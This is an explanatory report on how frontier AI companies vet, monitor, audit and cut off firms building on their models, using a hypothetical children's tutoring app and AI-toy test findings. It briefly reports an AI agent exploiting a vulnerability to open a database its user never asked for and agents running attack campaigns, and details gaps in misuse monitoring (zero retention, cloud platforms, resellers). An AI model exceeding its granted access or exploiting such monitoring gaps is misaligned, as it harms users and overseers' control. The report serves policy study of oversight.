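# Ongoing oversight, repeat audits and revocation of access for companies that build on frontier AI models

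## How companies build on frontier models and how their access is checked

Most companies that sell an AI product pay to use a model that another company trained. A *model company*, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, trains a large general-purpose model and sells access to it through an *API*, an interface that lets another firm's software send the model requests and receive answers. Such a model is called a *frontier model* if it is among the most capable of its time. A firm that builds a product or service on that access is a *deployer*. It could be a security company that looks for vulnerabilities in its clients' networks, the maker of a children's reading app, or two people with a recipe app.

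Model companies set binding rules for deployers, check some deployers at the start, monitor API traffic, and reserve the right to cut a deployer off. People disagree about whether the initial check is enough and who should do any later checks. The answers may well differ for the security company, the reading app and the recipe app.

### Who sees what, and who can change it

Building on other firms' models is a large business, but it is unevenly documented. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started with 36 model providers and used automated searches of news reports, press releases and company blogs from November 2022 to October 2026 to identify about 9,700 organisations. The figure includes chip makers and investors as well as deployers. The data miss private deals and are most thorough around the big model providers, so they are not a complete count of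 AI products.

In the simplest case, the model company gives a deployer access to its model, and the deployer serves end users. Often a cloud platform or reseller sits between the model company and the deployer.

The model company decides how the model behaves by default and when a new version replaces an old one. It also writes the *usage policy*, which sets out what deployers may use the model for. It can examine the requests and answers that pass through its own API, but it cannot see the deployer's age check, advertising or complaint handling. If the deployer buys through a cloud platform, the model company may not see the requests either. On Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models, Amazon does not share the traffic it retains with the model company and can suspend a customer itself, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

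The deployer controls nearly everything the user encounters. It writes the *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that goes to the model with every request and that users normally never see. It also chooses the filters, the log-in system and the customers. End users can only enter text, complain or stop using the product. But the deployer can't look inside the model, so when it has to explain why its product gave a certain answer, it must rely on explanations from the firms upstream. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) finds that this reliance reduces accuracy.

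*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) points out that each party generally sees only the part it manages. For example, any organisation along the chain can add a system prompt, but *Position is Power* (2025) notes that each can read only its own. If the finished product starts treating some group of people unfairly, no organisation can tell whether the cause is its own instructions, another organisation's, or the combination.

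Terms for companies that build on AI models vary between sources. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) defines "downstream developers" as firms that modify another company's model, for example by fine-tuning it (training it further on their own examples), and excludes firms that use a model unchanged. "Deployer" covers both kinds of firm. Under the EU AI Act, however, a "provider" develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, while a "deployer" uses an AI system under its own authority for more than personal purposes (European Commission, *Article 3*). The maker of a tutoring app would therefore be a provider, and a school that uses the app would be a deployer.

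### A tutoring app, from sign-up to launch

A hypothetical six-person company wants to sell a maths tutor for pupils aged 13 to 15. It signs up with OpenAI in early 2026.

*Vetting* is a check of who a deployer is and what it plans to build, made before it gets access. Under OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, the company may have to supply its legal name, address and registration number, an account of its activities or intended use, and a government ID for the person who signs up. OpenAI may also run a compliance or risk screening. The check applies only to certain models and features, and an applicant that fails keeps the access it already had. The required information does not include the product itself, which may not exist yet. When OpenAI introduced an earlier version of the ID check, Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, called it a "baby step" in IT Brew (2025).

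The company also agrees by contract to follow the developer's usage policy. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, collected such policies from 30 model developers and counted 127 distinct restrictions. Klyman found that the developers alone decide what counts as acceptable use and rarely disclose how they enforce their policies.

Products for children face further rules. OpenAI's *Under 18 API Guidance* calls for "reasonable steps" to keep content safe and suitable for the age group, such as filters, monitoring with a way to escalate high-risk conversations, and age checks where appropriate. Anthropic limits its own consumer apps to adults but lets other companies build products for minors on its API. When it first allowed this, it gave tutoring as an example of the benefit. It is a little unclear how binding Anthropic's conditions are, because its *Child safety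 guidance for developers* refers to safeguards that the company "requires" but lists them as measures that organisations "should" implement.

*Monitoring*, the continuous examination of requests and answers as they pass through the API, begins when the app launches on GPT-5. Automated classifiers sort the requests by risk. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a company whose requests are repeatedly classified as high-risk gets an error and a warning email, and if those requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, it loses access to the model.

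Suppose a fourteen-year-old keeps asking a company's AI maths tutor how to make a nerve agent. If the company attaches a safety identifier to each request, a scrambled code that stands for a single user, OpenAI can block only that pupil. OpenAI currently has no way to lift the block, and the company still has to stop the pupil from opening a new account. OpenAI recommends these codes but doesn't require them. A company that doesn't use them runs a greater risk that one pupil's misuse will cause every pupil to lose access to the tutor.

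OpenAI cannot learn from monitoring whether ten-year-olds are getting past the age check, or whether anyone reads the complaints from parents. Finding out requires an *audit*, an examination of the product, the safeguards and the organisation against stated requirements. An auditor might open an account with a false birth date, read the system prompt, steer a conversation with the tutor towards self-harm to see how it reacts, and ask what became of the last ten complaints. OpenAI reserves the right to audit companies that serve minors. Anthropic makes a stronger written commitment, telling such companies that it "will periodically audit" them. Neither specifies how often it will audit or what an audit consists of.

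### The first year

By the end of its first year the company is selling a different product, to different children, under a different owner.

Companies that build on a frontier model have to switch when its developer retires it. On June 11, 2026, OpenAI gave notice that GPT-5 would shut down on December 11, and it now recommends GPT-6.1 Sol as the replacement. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for generally available models, barring safety or compliance concerns. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets a minimum of 60 days. On September 30, 2026, Anthropic told customers using Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model would stop working on November 30. Both companies advise customers to test the replacement before they switch. The new model may well be safer, which is why OpenAI tells makers of products for minors to use its latest flagship models. But anyone who tested the tutor at launch tested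 it with the old model.

If pupils stop paying attention after ten minutes, a product manager who wants better numbers might add three lines to the system prompt telling the AI tutor to behave like a friend and ask about the pupil's day. The edit takes a minute and needs no outside approval. OpenAI receives the new text with every request, so a classifier or human reviewer could in principle notice it, but it breaks no obvious rule. Deployers increasingly hold the history of such edits themselves. OpenAI set November 30, 2026 as the end date for prompts stored on its platform and told customers to move them into their own code.

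Then a group of primary schools asks for a version of the tutor for nine-year-olds. OpenAI requires deployers to set up *zero data retention*, which means the model company does not store a customer's requests and answers, before they process personal data of children under 13. As a result, there is less of a record of what the tutor tells its youngest users than of what it tells older ones. The deployer is still "solely responsible", in OpenAI's words, for complying with the law, including the US statute on children's online privacy.

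Finally, a larger education firm buys the company and takes over its existing account, which was verified with the passport of a founder who has since left. OpenAI's verification instructions include no step for a change of owner or product.

A *re-audit* is an audit repeated after approval, whether on a schedule, at random or after a defined event. Any of these four changes could count as such an event. Deciding which changes are large enough to require a re-audit is harder, since requiring one after every edited prompt would overwhelm both inspectors and deployers.

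Suppose an auditor finds, on a re-audit, that the friendly tutor has been coaxing nine-year-olds into talking about trouble at home. Under its *Usage Policy*, Anthropic can warn the deployer, slow or limit its traffic, or suspend or terminate its access. *Suspension* stops access for a time, typically until the deployer has fixed the fault, while *revocation* ends it. A failed audit may lead to neither. Under Anthropic's process for children's products, a high rate of violations first leads to a request that the deployer put the safeguards in place. Anthropic acts against the account only if the deployer ignores the request or the violations continue. A deployer can also lose a model without any audit, under OpenAI's seven-day procedure.

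Revocation can also remove a special permission and leave ordinary access in place. This matters mostly for *dual-use work*, such as testing software for weaknesses, which can help both defenders and attackers. Anthropic runs a Cyber Verification Program through which users who do this work can apply for adjusted safeguards. A security company removed from the program could still use the model on ordinary terms, but the standard safeguards might block the work its clients pay for.

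### Four ways a deployer can cause harm

How much any of these checks helps depends on how the harm comes about.

Some deployers misuse models on purpose. When OpenAI introduced its ID check, it said that a "small minority of developers intentionally" broke its usage policies, as quoted by IT Brew. The tutoring company, for example, could have been set up to collect children's secrets. Vetting will stop such a firm if its owners have a record or an unconvincing cover story. A patient fraud will pass, and after that only monitoring its traffic or inspecting the company is likely to expose it.

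The product manager and the three lines are an example of carelessness. An identity check would not have helped, because the company is what it claims to be. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives reasons why firms in a supply chain miss risks that they helped to create: each keeps what it knows to itself, probably for commercial reasons, and some risks appear only when one firm's component is combined with another's. Williams and colleagues add that a legitimate improvement to a model can also help someone who wants to do damage. Anthropic tells deployers that they are "best positioned" to deal with the risks of their own products, since they control the design, the user base and the flow of content. That is fair as a statement about who has the information, but the product manager was in the same position and was still careless.

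A deployer can also be the victim of misuse if someone steals its API key, the string of characters its software uses much like a password to identify itself to the model company. A thief who copies the key can request malware in the tutoring company's name. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* tells deployers to revoke an exposed key promptly and replace it. Monitoring has a good chance of catching the theft, because requests for malware from a maths tutoring company stand out. An audit might have found beforehand that the key was badly stored. Cutting off the whole company would stop the thief, but it would also stop the lessons.

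Finally, a company can pass its access to others. The tutoring company's new owner might let a sister firm run an essay-writing service through the same account, or sell spare capacity to strangers. Anthropic forbids resale through unauthorised channels and forbids customers to give access to anyone Anthropic has banned. The danger is greater when the company has broader permissions. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier AI companies, warns that malicious actors could reach less protected capabilities through users with enhanced access. Vetting is weakest when access is passed on, because the firm that passed the check is no longer the one using the model.

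### The question in dispute

People disagree about whether to check a deployer once or to keep checking and be ready to revoke access. Some would vet deployers at the start and then leave them responsible for their own products, like other software sellers. Others would focus on monitoring live traffic, because an audit shows only what a product was doing on the day of the visit. A third group wants repeat audits scheduled by risk, frequent for a security company or a children's tutor and rare or absent for a recipe app. Some would give the power to inspect deployers and cut off their access to a public regulator rather than the model developer, which sells the access and may compete with its customers.

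## The case for checking a deployer once

Under the lightest arrangement, a deployer passes vetting, accepts the usage policy, and is then responsible to its customers and the courts for its product. Nobody inspects it again unless something goes wrong.

Model companies hold much of this view. Anthropic tells developers that they are responsible for putting appropriate safeguards on their own products. Landymore reports in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that OpenAI has said toymakers using its models have to "keep minors safe". But both companies also monitor deployers' API traffic after sign-up.

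### Why a light check might be enough

A deployer deals with its users every day, unlike an outside auditor. Anthropic tells developers that there is "no single correct architecture" for a child safety programme, because the right measures depend on the size of the product, where users can submit content, and local law. An auditor with a standard checklist might spend time asking the company behind a reading app about chat moderation when the app's users cannot chat with each other.

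Audits of small customers also take a lot of work for what they find. Suppose a model company has 50,000 deployers and an auditor spends two days a year on each. That comes to 100,000 working days a year, or about 450 full-time auditors. If one deployer in a hundred has a serious fault, and an audit finds half of these faults, each discovery takes 400 days of work. That is hard to justify for faults like wrong oven temperatures in a recipe app.

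These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the assumed fault rate of one in a hundred. In November 2026 the US Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), a consumer group, reported on tests of seven toys. Two of them ended up in sexually explicit conversations with the researchers, according to KERO's *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*. If two in seven AI toys had such a fault, each discovery would take only 14 days of work. PIRG presumably didn't pick its toys at random, so the true rate is probably lower. It would have to be much lower before the argument about work per discovery held as well for toys as it does for recipes.

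Heavy review favours large firms. If preparing for an audit takes one person three weeks, a six-person company loses about 1% of its year's work, while a company of 6,000 loses about 0.001%. The large company probably has a compliance department already. Ambrose (2026) raises a related concern about legislation in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank. Ambrose warns that the nearly 100 chatbot safety bills introduced in US states could become a patchwork that complicates compliance without protecting children, and prefers industry standards, parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms.

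Slow checks delay good products along with bad ones. The National (2025) reported that even PIRG accepts that chatbots could give children personalised help with learning.

A deployer that expects to be held liable for the harm it causes also has a reason to fix any fault that is cheaper to fix than to pay for, and it can do this without an inspector telling it how. Much of the necessary law already exists in the United States. EPIC, a privacy group, lists the powers that enforcers can use against harmful chatbots, including the federal statute on children's online privacy, state privacy laws, and the rules against unfair or deceptive business practices. Because EPIC wants more enforcement and does not favor self-regulation, its list is fairly good evidence that deployers face legal risk.

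How well liability works as an incentive depends on who gets hurt and whether they find out, and it is weakest for some of the products that worry people most. A security company's clients are businesses with lawyers, and they will notice if its software takes down their network. A four-year-old may never mention what the teddy bear said. A small toymaker also can't lose more than it owns, and a parent may find it very hard to sue one based abroad.

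### Usage policies as contracts

A company accepted OpenAI's *Business Terms* (2023) by signing up, and those terms incorporated the usage policies, so a deployer that broke a usage rule also broke its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) say that customers who break the rules may lose access and that they can appeal. OpenAI does not have to wait for a court to find that the product harmed someone before it revokes access.

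The contract also keeps applying after the initial check, which is probably the best answer to the worry that products change. Suppose the tutoring company adds a feature that decides which pupils move up to the advanced class. OpenAI forbids customers to automate high-stakes decisions in education without human review, so a person at the company has to review those decisions, even though nobody at OpenAI has looked at the feature. OpenAI can also change the rules for existing customers. It announced its latest changes on October 21, 2026, and they took effect on November 20.

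All this assumes that deployers read the rules and that the model company notices when they break them. Developers who signed up as "individuals" rather than "organizations" never saw Anthropic's extra rules for products that serve minors, according to NBC News Clone's *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*, a rewritten copy of an NBC News article. If the tutor breaks OpenAI's rules, parents can complain to OpenAI, but they generally can't enforce the rules themselves because they are not party to the contract.

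### OpenAI's review of applications, 2020 to 2022

OpenAI used to check much more before launch. When it opened its first API in June 2020, to sell access to its GPT-3 language models, it admitted only selected customers. Every application also had to go through a "mandatory production review process" before it went live. Reviewers asked whether OpenAI supported this kind of use, how open-ended and how risky the application was, how the developer planned to deal with misuse, and who the end users were.

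OpenAI gave a lot of weight to how open-ended an application was, reasoning that people could easily abuse one that let them generate large amounts of text from any prompt. Developers could make their products safer by keeping a human in the loop, filtering the output, limiting its length, or restricting the topics. A tutor that discussed only maths would have fitted these criteria much better than a teddy bear that chats about anything. In February 2021 OpenAI clarified that it did not permit generators of tweets and Instagram posts.

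The review workload was modest at first. *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (OpenAI, 2021) reported in March 2021 that more than 300 applications were using GPT-3 and tens of thousands of developers were building on the platform, but reviewers had to examine only the products that were close to launch. That November, OpenAI (2021) abolished the waiting list so that developers in supported countries could sign up and start experimenting immediately, but it continued to review applications before they went live.

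OpenAI ended the review in two steps, according to the change log of its usage policies. From October 25, 2022, developers still submitted their applications but no longer had to wait for approval. On November 9, OpenAI stopped asking them to register applications and said it would look for violations using automated and manual methods. Press reports put the change in March 2023 because OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT and Whisper APIs* listed it that month among recent improvements for developers.

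OpenAI gave several reasons. It expected the new system to prevent misuse more effectively while "reducing up-front friction for developers", according to a notice that a developer copied into the forum thread *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*. Engadget's *OpenAI will let developers build ChatGPT into their apps* reported that OpenAI also said its monitoring had improved and "the overwhelming majority of apps were approved" anyway. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, said at the time that one of the company's biggest concerns was how to become "super friendly to developers". A company that sells access has a commercial reason to want that, but the other reasons could still be true.

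The approval rate is important evidence for light checks because it comes from a company that had tried heavy ones, but it is ambiguous. The reviewers may have been wasting their time on harmless products, or developers may have added filters because they knew someone would ask about them, and people with bad plans may never have applied. "Overwhelming majority" also isn't an exact figure, and a review that rejected 2% of applications could be well worth doing if the 2% included the worst ones.

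Monitoring also replaced only part of what the reviewers did. Reviewers could ask the developer about a product and learn that it was meant for four-year-olds.

OpenAI's current policies still require advance approval for a few uses: national security work, law enforcement work, and running a platform that gives third parties direct access to OpenAI's models. When OpenAI makes an exception to its rules for a partner, the exception covers only the use and conditions it approved. A company that only builds an OpenAI model into its own app does not need approval as an intermediary. Most toymakers and tutoring companies fall into this group.

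### PIRG's sign-up test

In March 2026 PIRG's Education Fund published *Not for Kids. Found in Toys*, for which its researchers tried to become customers of five model companies under the name "PIRG AI Toy Inc". Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI "asked no substantive vetting questions", according to the report as quoted in The Defender's *‘Not for Kids’*. The researchers had to give basic information such as an email address and a credit card, and tick a box confirming they had read the fine print. Landymore reported that only Anthropic asked how they intended to use its models and whether they were planning a product for minors.

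NBC News Clone leaves Meta off the list of companies, but The Defender and Landymore both include it, so the longer list is probably right.

The researchers then used three platforms to build a chatbot that imitated an AI teddy bear for children, taking less than 15 minutes each time. NBC News Clone identifies the platforms as Google's, OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Google forbids customers to use its models in products aimed at under-18s or likely to reach them, but nothing in the sign-up process stopped the researchers. Anthropic's question didn't stop them either, though Anthropic allows products for minors. The question can only help if someone follows up on the answer.

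PIRG also found more than 20 toys on sale that were advertised as running on OpenAI's models and five advertised as running on Google's. Some of these claims are doubtful. According to NBC News Clone, some toymakers misspelled the names of OpenAI's products or said they used both companies' systems.

OpenAI replied that its policies apply to every developer, that it acts against those who break them, and that it runs classifiers to help prevent harm to minors. Anthropic said that developers must use age-appropriate guardrails and tell users they are dealing with AI. Google and xAI did not reply to NBC News, and Meta did not immediately respond to The Defender. OpenAI and Anthropic described what they expect of developers after sign-up, but did not explain why a model company would not ask a firm with "Toy" in its name what it was making. R.J. Cross, who led the research, told Landymore that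 in the companies' place she would at least want a list of everyone who had said they were making a product for children. Until 2022, OpenAI could have drawn up such a list from its own reviews.

### A weak check or a single check?

PIRG's test is good evidence that the sign-up procedures of early 2026 were poor. It is much weaker evidence on whether one check can be enough, since four of the five companies hardly checked at all. It also couldn't test the rest of the arrangement. No children were talking to the simulated teddy bear, so there were no worrying conversations for a classifier to flag and no injured customer to sue.

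A serious single check would look more like OpenAI's old review. The model company would ask every deployer who its product was for. If the answer was children, someone would read the system prompt and try the product before launch, and a bear that took 15 minutes to build would probably fail. The recipe app would need only a few seconds to answer. A toymaker could lie, but the model company would have a clear reason to cut off its access once the toy appeared in a shop.

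The tryout would have to be fairly long. In tests PIRG reported in November 2026, the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, a toy, began to lose its safeguards after about 20 minutes, and the GoLabs AI Panda did so after 30 to 40, according to KERO. The Panda could also resume a conversation a month later, and restarting it did not restore its safeguards. An examiner who chatted with the Panda for ten minutes would have passed it. This is a reason to make the first check longer, but it does not by itself show that the check needs repeating.

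People who want to rely on contracts especially need a good entry check. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025) reports that the toymaker FoloToy lost its access. The threat of that happening means little if a company that loses access can sign up again under another name.

PIRG itself wants better vetting, and in November 2026 Cross was still asking AI companies to vet the developers who put their models in toys, KERO reported. Some lawmakers have gone much further, deciding that contracts and ordinary law are not enough for these products. New York has enacted a five-year ban on selling toys that contain AI chatbots, and California a four-year moratorium on toys with companion chatbots for children under 16, according to Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand*. Ambrose opposes blanket bans, arguing that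 they cut children off from useful tools. Amazon has chosen something closer to a single check. It now requires approval before anyone can sell an AI toy in its store, when there is a finished toy to examine.

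## The case for watching use continuously instead of repeating audits

An auditor who visits a company once a year sees one day of its product's use, while the model company can check every request on every day. OpenAI reasoned roughly this way in 2022, when it stopped reviewing applications before launch and relied on monitoring. The same argument applies to repeat audits, which may add little if the model company is already watching the traffic.

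Continuous monitoring can catch failures that appear only late in a conversation, as with the GoLabs AI Panda, the toy that lost its safeguards after 30 to 40 minutes. If a toy like this runs on a model company's API, the company can monitor the fortieth minute as well as the first. Continuous monitoring can also catch misuse sooner. A thief who steals a tutoring company's API key on Tuesday can be using it on Wednesday, long before an audit the following spring.

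Monitoring is also harder to prepare for than an audit. A company that knows an inspector is coming can tidy up its system prompt and answer old complaints, but it can't easily clean up every request it sends. Monitoring requires almost no work from honest companies, which matters a lot to a firm of six people. It can also reveal problems that nobody at the company intended or noticed. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that exploits a software vulnerability to get into an internal database its user never asked it to open.

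### From a flagged request to a ban

Monitoring starts with classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as "chemistry homework" and "possible weapons request". The Frontier Model Forum lists several types, including models trained for this one task and general language models working from written instructions. A *probe* takes the numbers inside the main model while that model processes a request and uses them to estimate whether the subject is dangerous.

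Some classifiers run while the user waits and can block an answer. Anthropic also runs more powerful ones offline to look for jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. An offline check comes too late to stop the answer, but it can take longer and be more thorough.

Classifiers make mistakes, and harmful requests are rare, so most flags may well be false. Suppose a model company handles a million requests a day, of which ten are harmful. A classifier that catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags one harmless request in a thousand will flag nine harmful requests and about 1,000 harmless ones. If the company banned someone for every flag, it would issue more than a hundred wrongful bans for each justified one.

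Grouping the flags by account makes misuse much easier to find. If the false flags are scattered over hundreds of accounts and the nine real ones all come from one account in one afternoon, that account stands out. Grouping can also expose misuse in which each request looks harmless by itself. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) gives espionage and data extortion campaigns as examples. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic documented an operation targeting roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

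Then people look at what the software found. By default, Anthropic's staff cannot read stored conversations from business customers using its most capable models. A flag can give a small group of approved reviewers access to them, and a log they cannot alter records each time they look. A reviewer might notice that the account asking about malware belongs to a security company, or that a "weapons" request came from someone writing a novel.

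The model company can respond with a warning, a suspension or termination, and banned users can appeal. Some investigations start with information from outside the company. OpenAI began investigating a scam operation in Cambodia after a lead from WhatsApp, according to its *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). Anthropic pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for signs of jailbreaks.

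### How many accounts get banned

Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans in each six-month period. Its *Platform Security* (2025) reported 1.1 million for the second half of 2024. Its *System Trust and Reporting* reported 690,000 for the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and 1.45 million for the second half (Anthropic, 2026). When Anthropic updated the page in July 2026, it reported 11.4 million for the latest six months, nearly eight times the figure for the second half of 2025.

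That is about 63,000 bans a day. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each one, Anthropic would need around 1,300 people working eight hours a day, seven days a week. So software presumably makes most of these decisions, and people see only a small share of the cases.

Users appealed 398,000 times in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans. That is about 11% of appeals, up from about 4% in the second half of 2024. The bans may have become less accurate, or Anthropic may have become more generous on appeal. It's also hard to say anything about the large majority of banned users who never appealed, though some were probably innocent and just opened another account.

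These totals are nearly useless for judging enforcement against deployers. Anthropic does not separate companies that build products from people who use its chat app, so a throwaway account counts the same as a toymaker with 50,000 customers. The totals also include enforcement for breaches of its commercial terms and its rules on supported countries. The jump to 11.4 million could be mostly fake sign-ups. The reports Anthropic publishes under the EU's Digital Services Act do not fill the gap, because they cover only certain features of its consumer app.

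OpenAI has publicly reported disrupting more than 40 networks since February 2024, including scams and covert influence operations. A network may use one account or hundreds, so the two companies' figures can't be compared.

Anthropic's child safety figures show more clearly what automated detection does well. In the first half of 2026 the company sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a US clearing house for such cases. About 84% came from matching material against known abuse images. Only 193 concerned harms such as grooming, enticement, trafficking or imminent danger to a child. Grooming is much closer to what might go wrong in a conversation with a teddy bear. The low number may mean that grooming is rare on Anthropic's services, or that it is much harder to detect than a copy of a known image.

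*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 model developers on 100 indicators, giving one point for each kind of information they disclosed. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024, but the two years are not directly comparable because 55 of the indicators were new and the researchers had made some of the others stricter. IBM scored 95 and xAI 14, while Anthropic, Google, Amazon and OpenAI were in a middle group that averaged 36.

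Only two of the 100 indicators directly cover enforcement of the usage policy: whether the company explains its methods and whether it publishes statistics. The researchers dropped earlier indicators about whether companies justify their enforcement decisions and allow appeals. A company could therefore score highly overall while disclosing nothing about enforcement. It could presumably also earn the point for statistics by publishing a single total, as Anthropic does, from which a deployer could not work out how often similar companies lose access.

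Wan and colleagues suggest that the largest companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little reason to aim for a high one. This weakens the case for relying on monitoring, because outsiders mostly have to take the model company's word that it works, whereas an audit produces findings that someone else could read.

### What the traffic doesn't show

The model company can read a conversation without knowing that one of the speakers is a four-year-old. The toy's box may say "ages 3 and up", but that label isn't included in the API requests. The company also can't tell from the requests whether the deployer has a contract to sell children's transcripts to a data broker. An auditor could ask to see that contract.

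Classifiers also find only the kinds of harm they were built to find. The Frontier Model Forum's account of monitoring focuses on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, serious cyberattacks, and AI systems acting dangerously on their own. Classifiers for these harms would not flag an AI maths tutor that coaxes nine-year-olds into talking about trouble at home.

A model company could also build a classifier for that, and OpenAI says it already runs classifiers to help prevent harm to minors. But a sentence that is fine for an adult can be wrong for a child, so the classifier works much better if it has information about who the product is for. The system prompt sometimes shows this. Otherwise the model company has to ask, and four of the five companies in PIRG's sign-up test did not. Good monitoring of children's products therefore still depends partly on the initial check,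 even though monitoring was supposed to make that check less important.

Security companies have nearly the opposite problem, because their legitimate requests look alarming. The text of an authorised break-in test can be identical to that of a real break-in. The difference is the client's permission, which is probably in a signed document that the model company never sees. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the company asks for evidence before it relaxes its safeguards and then, by default, keeps the data so that it can watch for misuse. Vetting gives the model company the context it needs to monitor this kind of work usefully.

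A deployer's traffic also mixes requests from many end users, which makes its flags harder to interpret. Suppose the tutoring company grows until it sends 200,000 of the million requests in the earlier example and collects about 200 false flags a day. If the model company judges accounts by their number of flags, it will suspend the tutor just for having many users. If it judges them by their rate of flags, the tutor will look normal even when one pupil makes nine dangerous requests, because these raise the total only from 200 to 209. Safety identifiers, which are optional codes for individual users, solve much of this problem where deployers use them, because the model company can then group the flags by pupil.

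OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) also notes that people running misuse operations may use different companies' AI models at different stages. Each company then sees only part of the traffic, which may not look serious on its own. The lead from WhatsApp shows that companies can share what they know, though this takes some luck and goodwill. An auditor inside the deployer could simply ask which models it uses and for what.

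### Zero data retention and the customer's own cloud

Comparing requests over time requires a record of them. Under zero data retention, a classifier can still check each request as it passes, but nobody can compare today's requests with last week's or read the conversation behind a flag. OpenAI makes a narrow exception for images flagged as possible child abuse material, which it keeps because US law requires it to report them.

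Model companies have strong privacy reasons not to store customers' conversations. A law firm's requests may contain privileged documents, and a drug company's may contain safety reports that only certain trained staff are allowed to see. If the model company stores this material, the customer may have to notify its own clients and rewrite its contracts. Stored conversations can also leak, and governments can demand them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) argues that retention requirements conflict with many organisations' security obligations and with their promises to the people they serve.

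Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has nevertheless required 30 days' retention for its most capable (Mythos-class) models, even from most business customers that previously had zero retention. It expected the policy to "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", as the Bloomberg reporter Metz quotes it in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, and to put its business at risk if competitors did not follow. A company rarely accepts unpopularity and risk like this without a reason, so the policy is decent evidence that Anthropic thinks checking requests one at a time misses important things. It is weaker evidence for the exact period, because Anthropic never argued that detection required 30 days, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out.

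Customers pushed back, and OpenAI and Anthropic have each since proposed a compromise. OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing in August 2026. Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in September and opened a public beta on November 23.

Under Anthropic's system, the customer stores the record for 30 days in its own cloud account and holds the encryption keys. Automated software periodically scans the record for patterns across requests. If it finds one, the customer's security team gets an alert that contains neither the requests nor the answers. Metz reports that Anthropic also gets an alert but cannot open the data behind it. In OpenAI's version, OpenAI learns only the category and severity of the problem, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. A customer can share the conversations if it wants to appeal.

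Continuous monitoring suits a bank well because the bank has more reason than anyone to want to know if its key has been stolen. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the software looks for signs of stolen credentials and for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons capabilities. Anthropic designed the system with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. The customers also include deployers such as Cognition, which sells an AI software engineer.

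The arrangement works much less well when the deployer is causing the harm. If the tutoring company had been set up to collect children's secrets, an alert would go to the people collecting them and would mainly warn them that the software had detected something. Anthropic would get its own alert but would have to decide whether to cut off a paying customer without seeing any of what happened. The system also doesn't check for that kind of harm.

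Even honest small companies may struggle. Help Net Security writes that "the alert queue is now yours to staff," but a six-person company has no security team. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that the software stores the safety record in a protected format that the customer's staff cannot read directly. To see what went wrong, they would probably have to search their own logs, if they kept any.

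Coverage also has gaps. On Anthropic's own platform, the arrangement applies to ordinary requests to the model but does not automatically extend to data stored by other features, such as uploaded files or batch job results. Anthropic also hasn't said how long a stretch of traffic the software analyses at once, which matters for misuse that unfolds slowly. OpenAI had disclosed even less about its system at the preview stage. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that the technical details were not public, so outsiders could not check the claim that the system finds patterns without anyone at OpenAI reading the content.

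The compromise keeps much of the automated monitoring but removes the model company's human reviewer. For a deployer on these terms, an audit may be the only time anyone independent reads what the product said. Good monitoring might still justify longer gaps between audits, but it would be odd to drop audits for these deployers in particular.

OpenAI may go further. Metz reports that the company is testing a way to hide requests and answers from itself, even while its model is processing them. Automated checks could perhaps run inside the sealed system, but OpenAI's staff would not be able to read the requests or answers.

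### Cloud platforms and resellers

When a deployer rents one of Anthropic's most capable models through Amazon Bedrock or Google's Agent Platform, the cloud provider keeps even the records that Anthropic requires. Anthropic's *Zero data retention* says that the zero-retention terms for Claude Code, the company's programming tool, apply only on Anthropic's own platform, and that customers elsewhere must check the cloud provider's policy.

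Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program requires human review of automated safety flags by default, which Anthropic says Bedrock "doesn't yet support". In October 2026 the program was therefore open on Bedrock only to organisations with an exemption from data retention. Anthropic planned to admit others through Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Amazon itself operates on Bedrock. That would let more security companies into the program without human review by Anthropic.

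The blind spot is avoidable. On Google's platform, a security company that wants to join the same program has to turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model it uses. The difference between the two platforms seems to come from engineering and contracts, and a model company with enough bargaining power could probably insist on similar data sharing on other platforms.

If a reseller serves 40 small companies through one account, the model company may see a single customer whose traffic includes recipes, maths lessons and a talking bear's conversations. Grouping flags by account then does little to identify which product is at fault, and suspending the account would cut off all 40 companies. The reseller could attach a code for each company, much as a deployer can for each pupil, but the model company would have to trust it to do so honestly.

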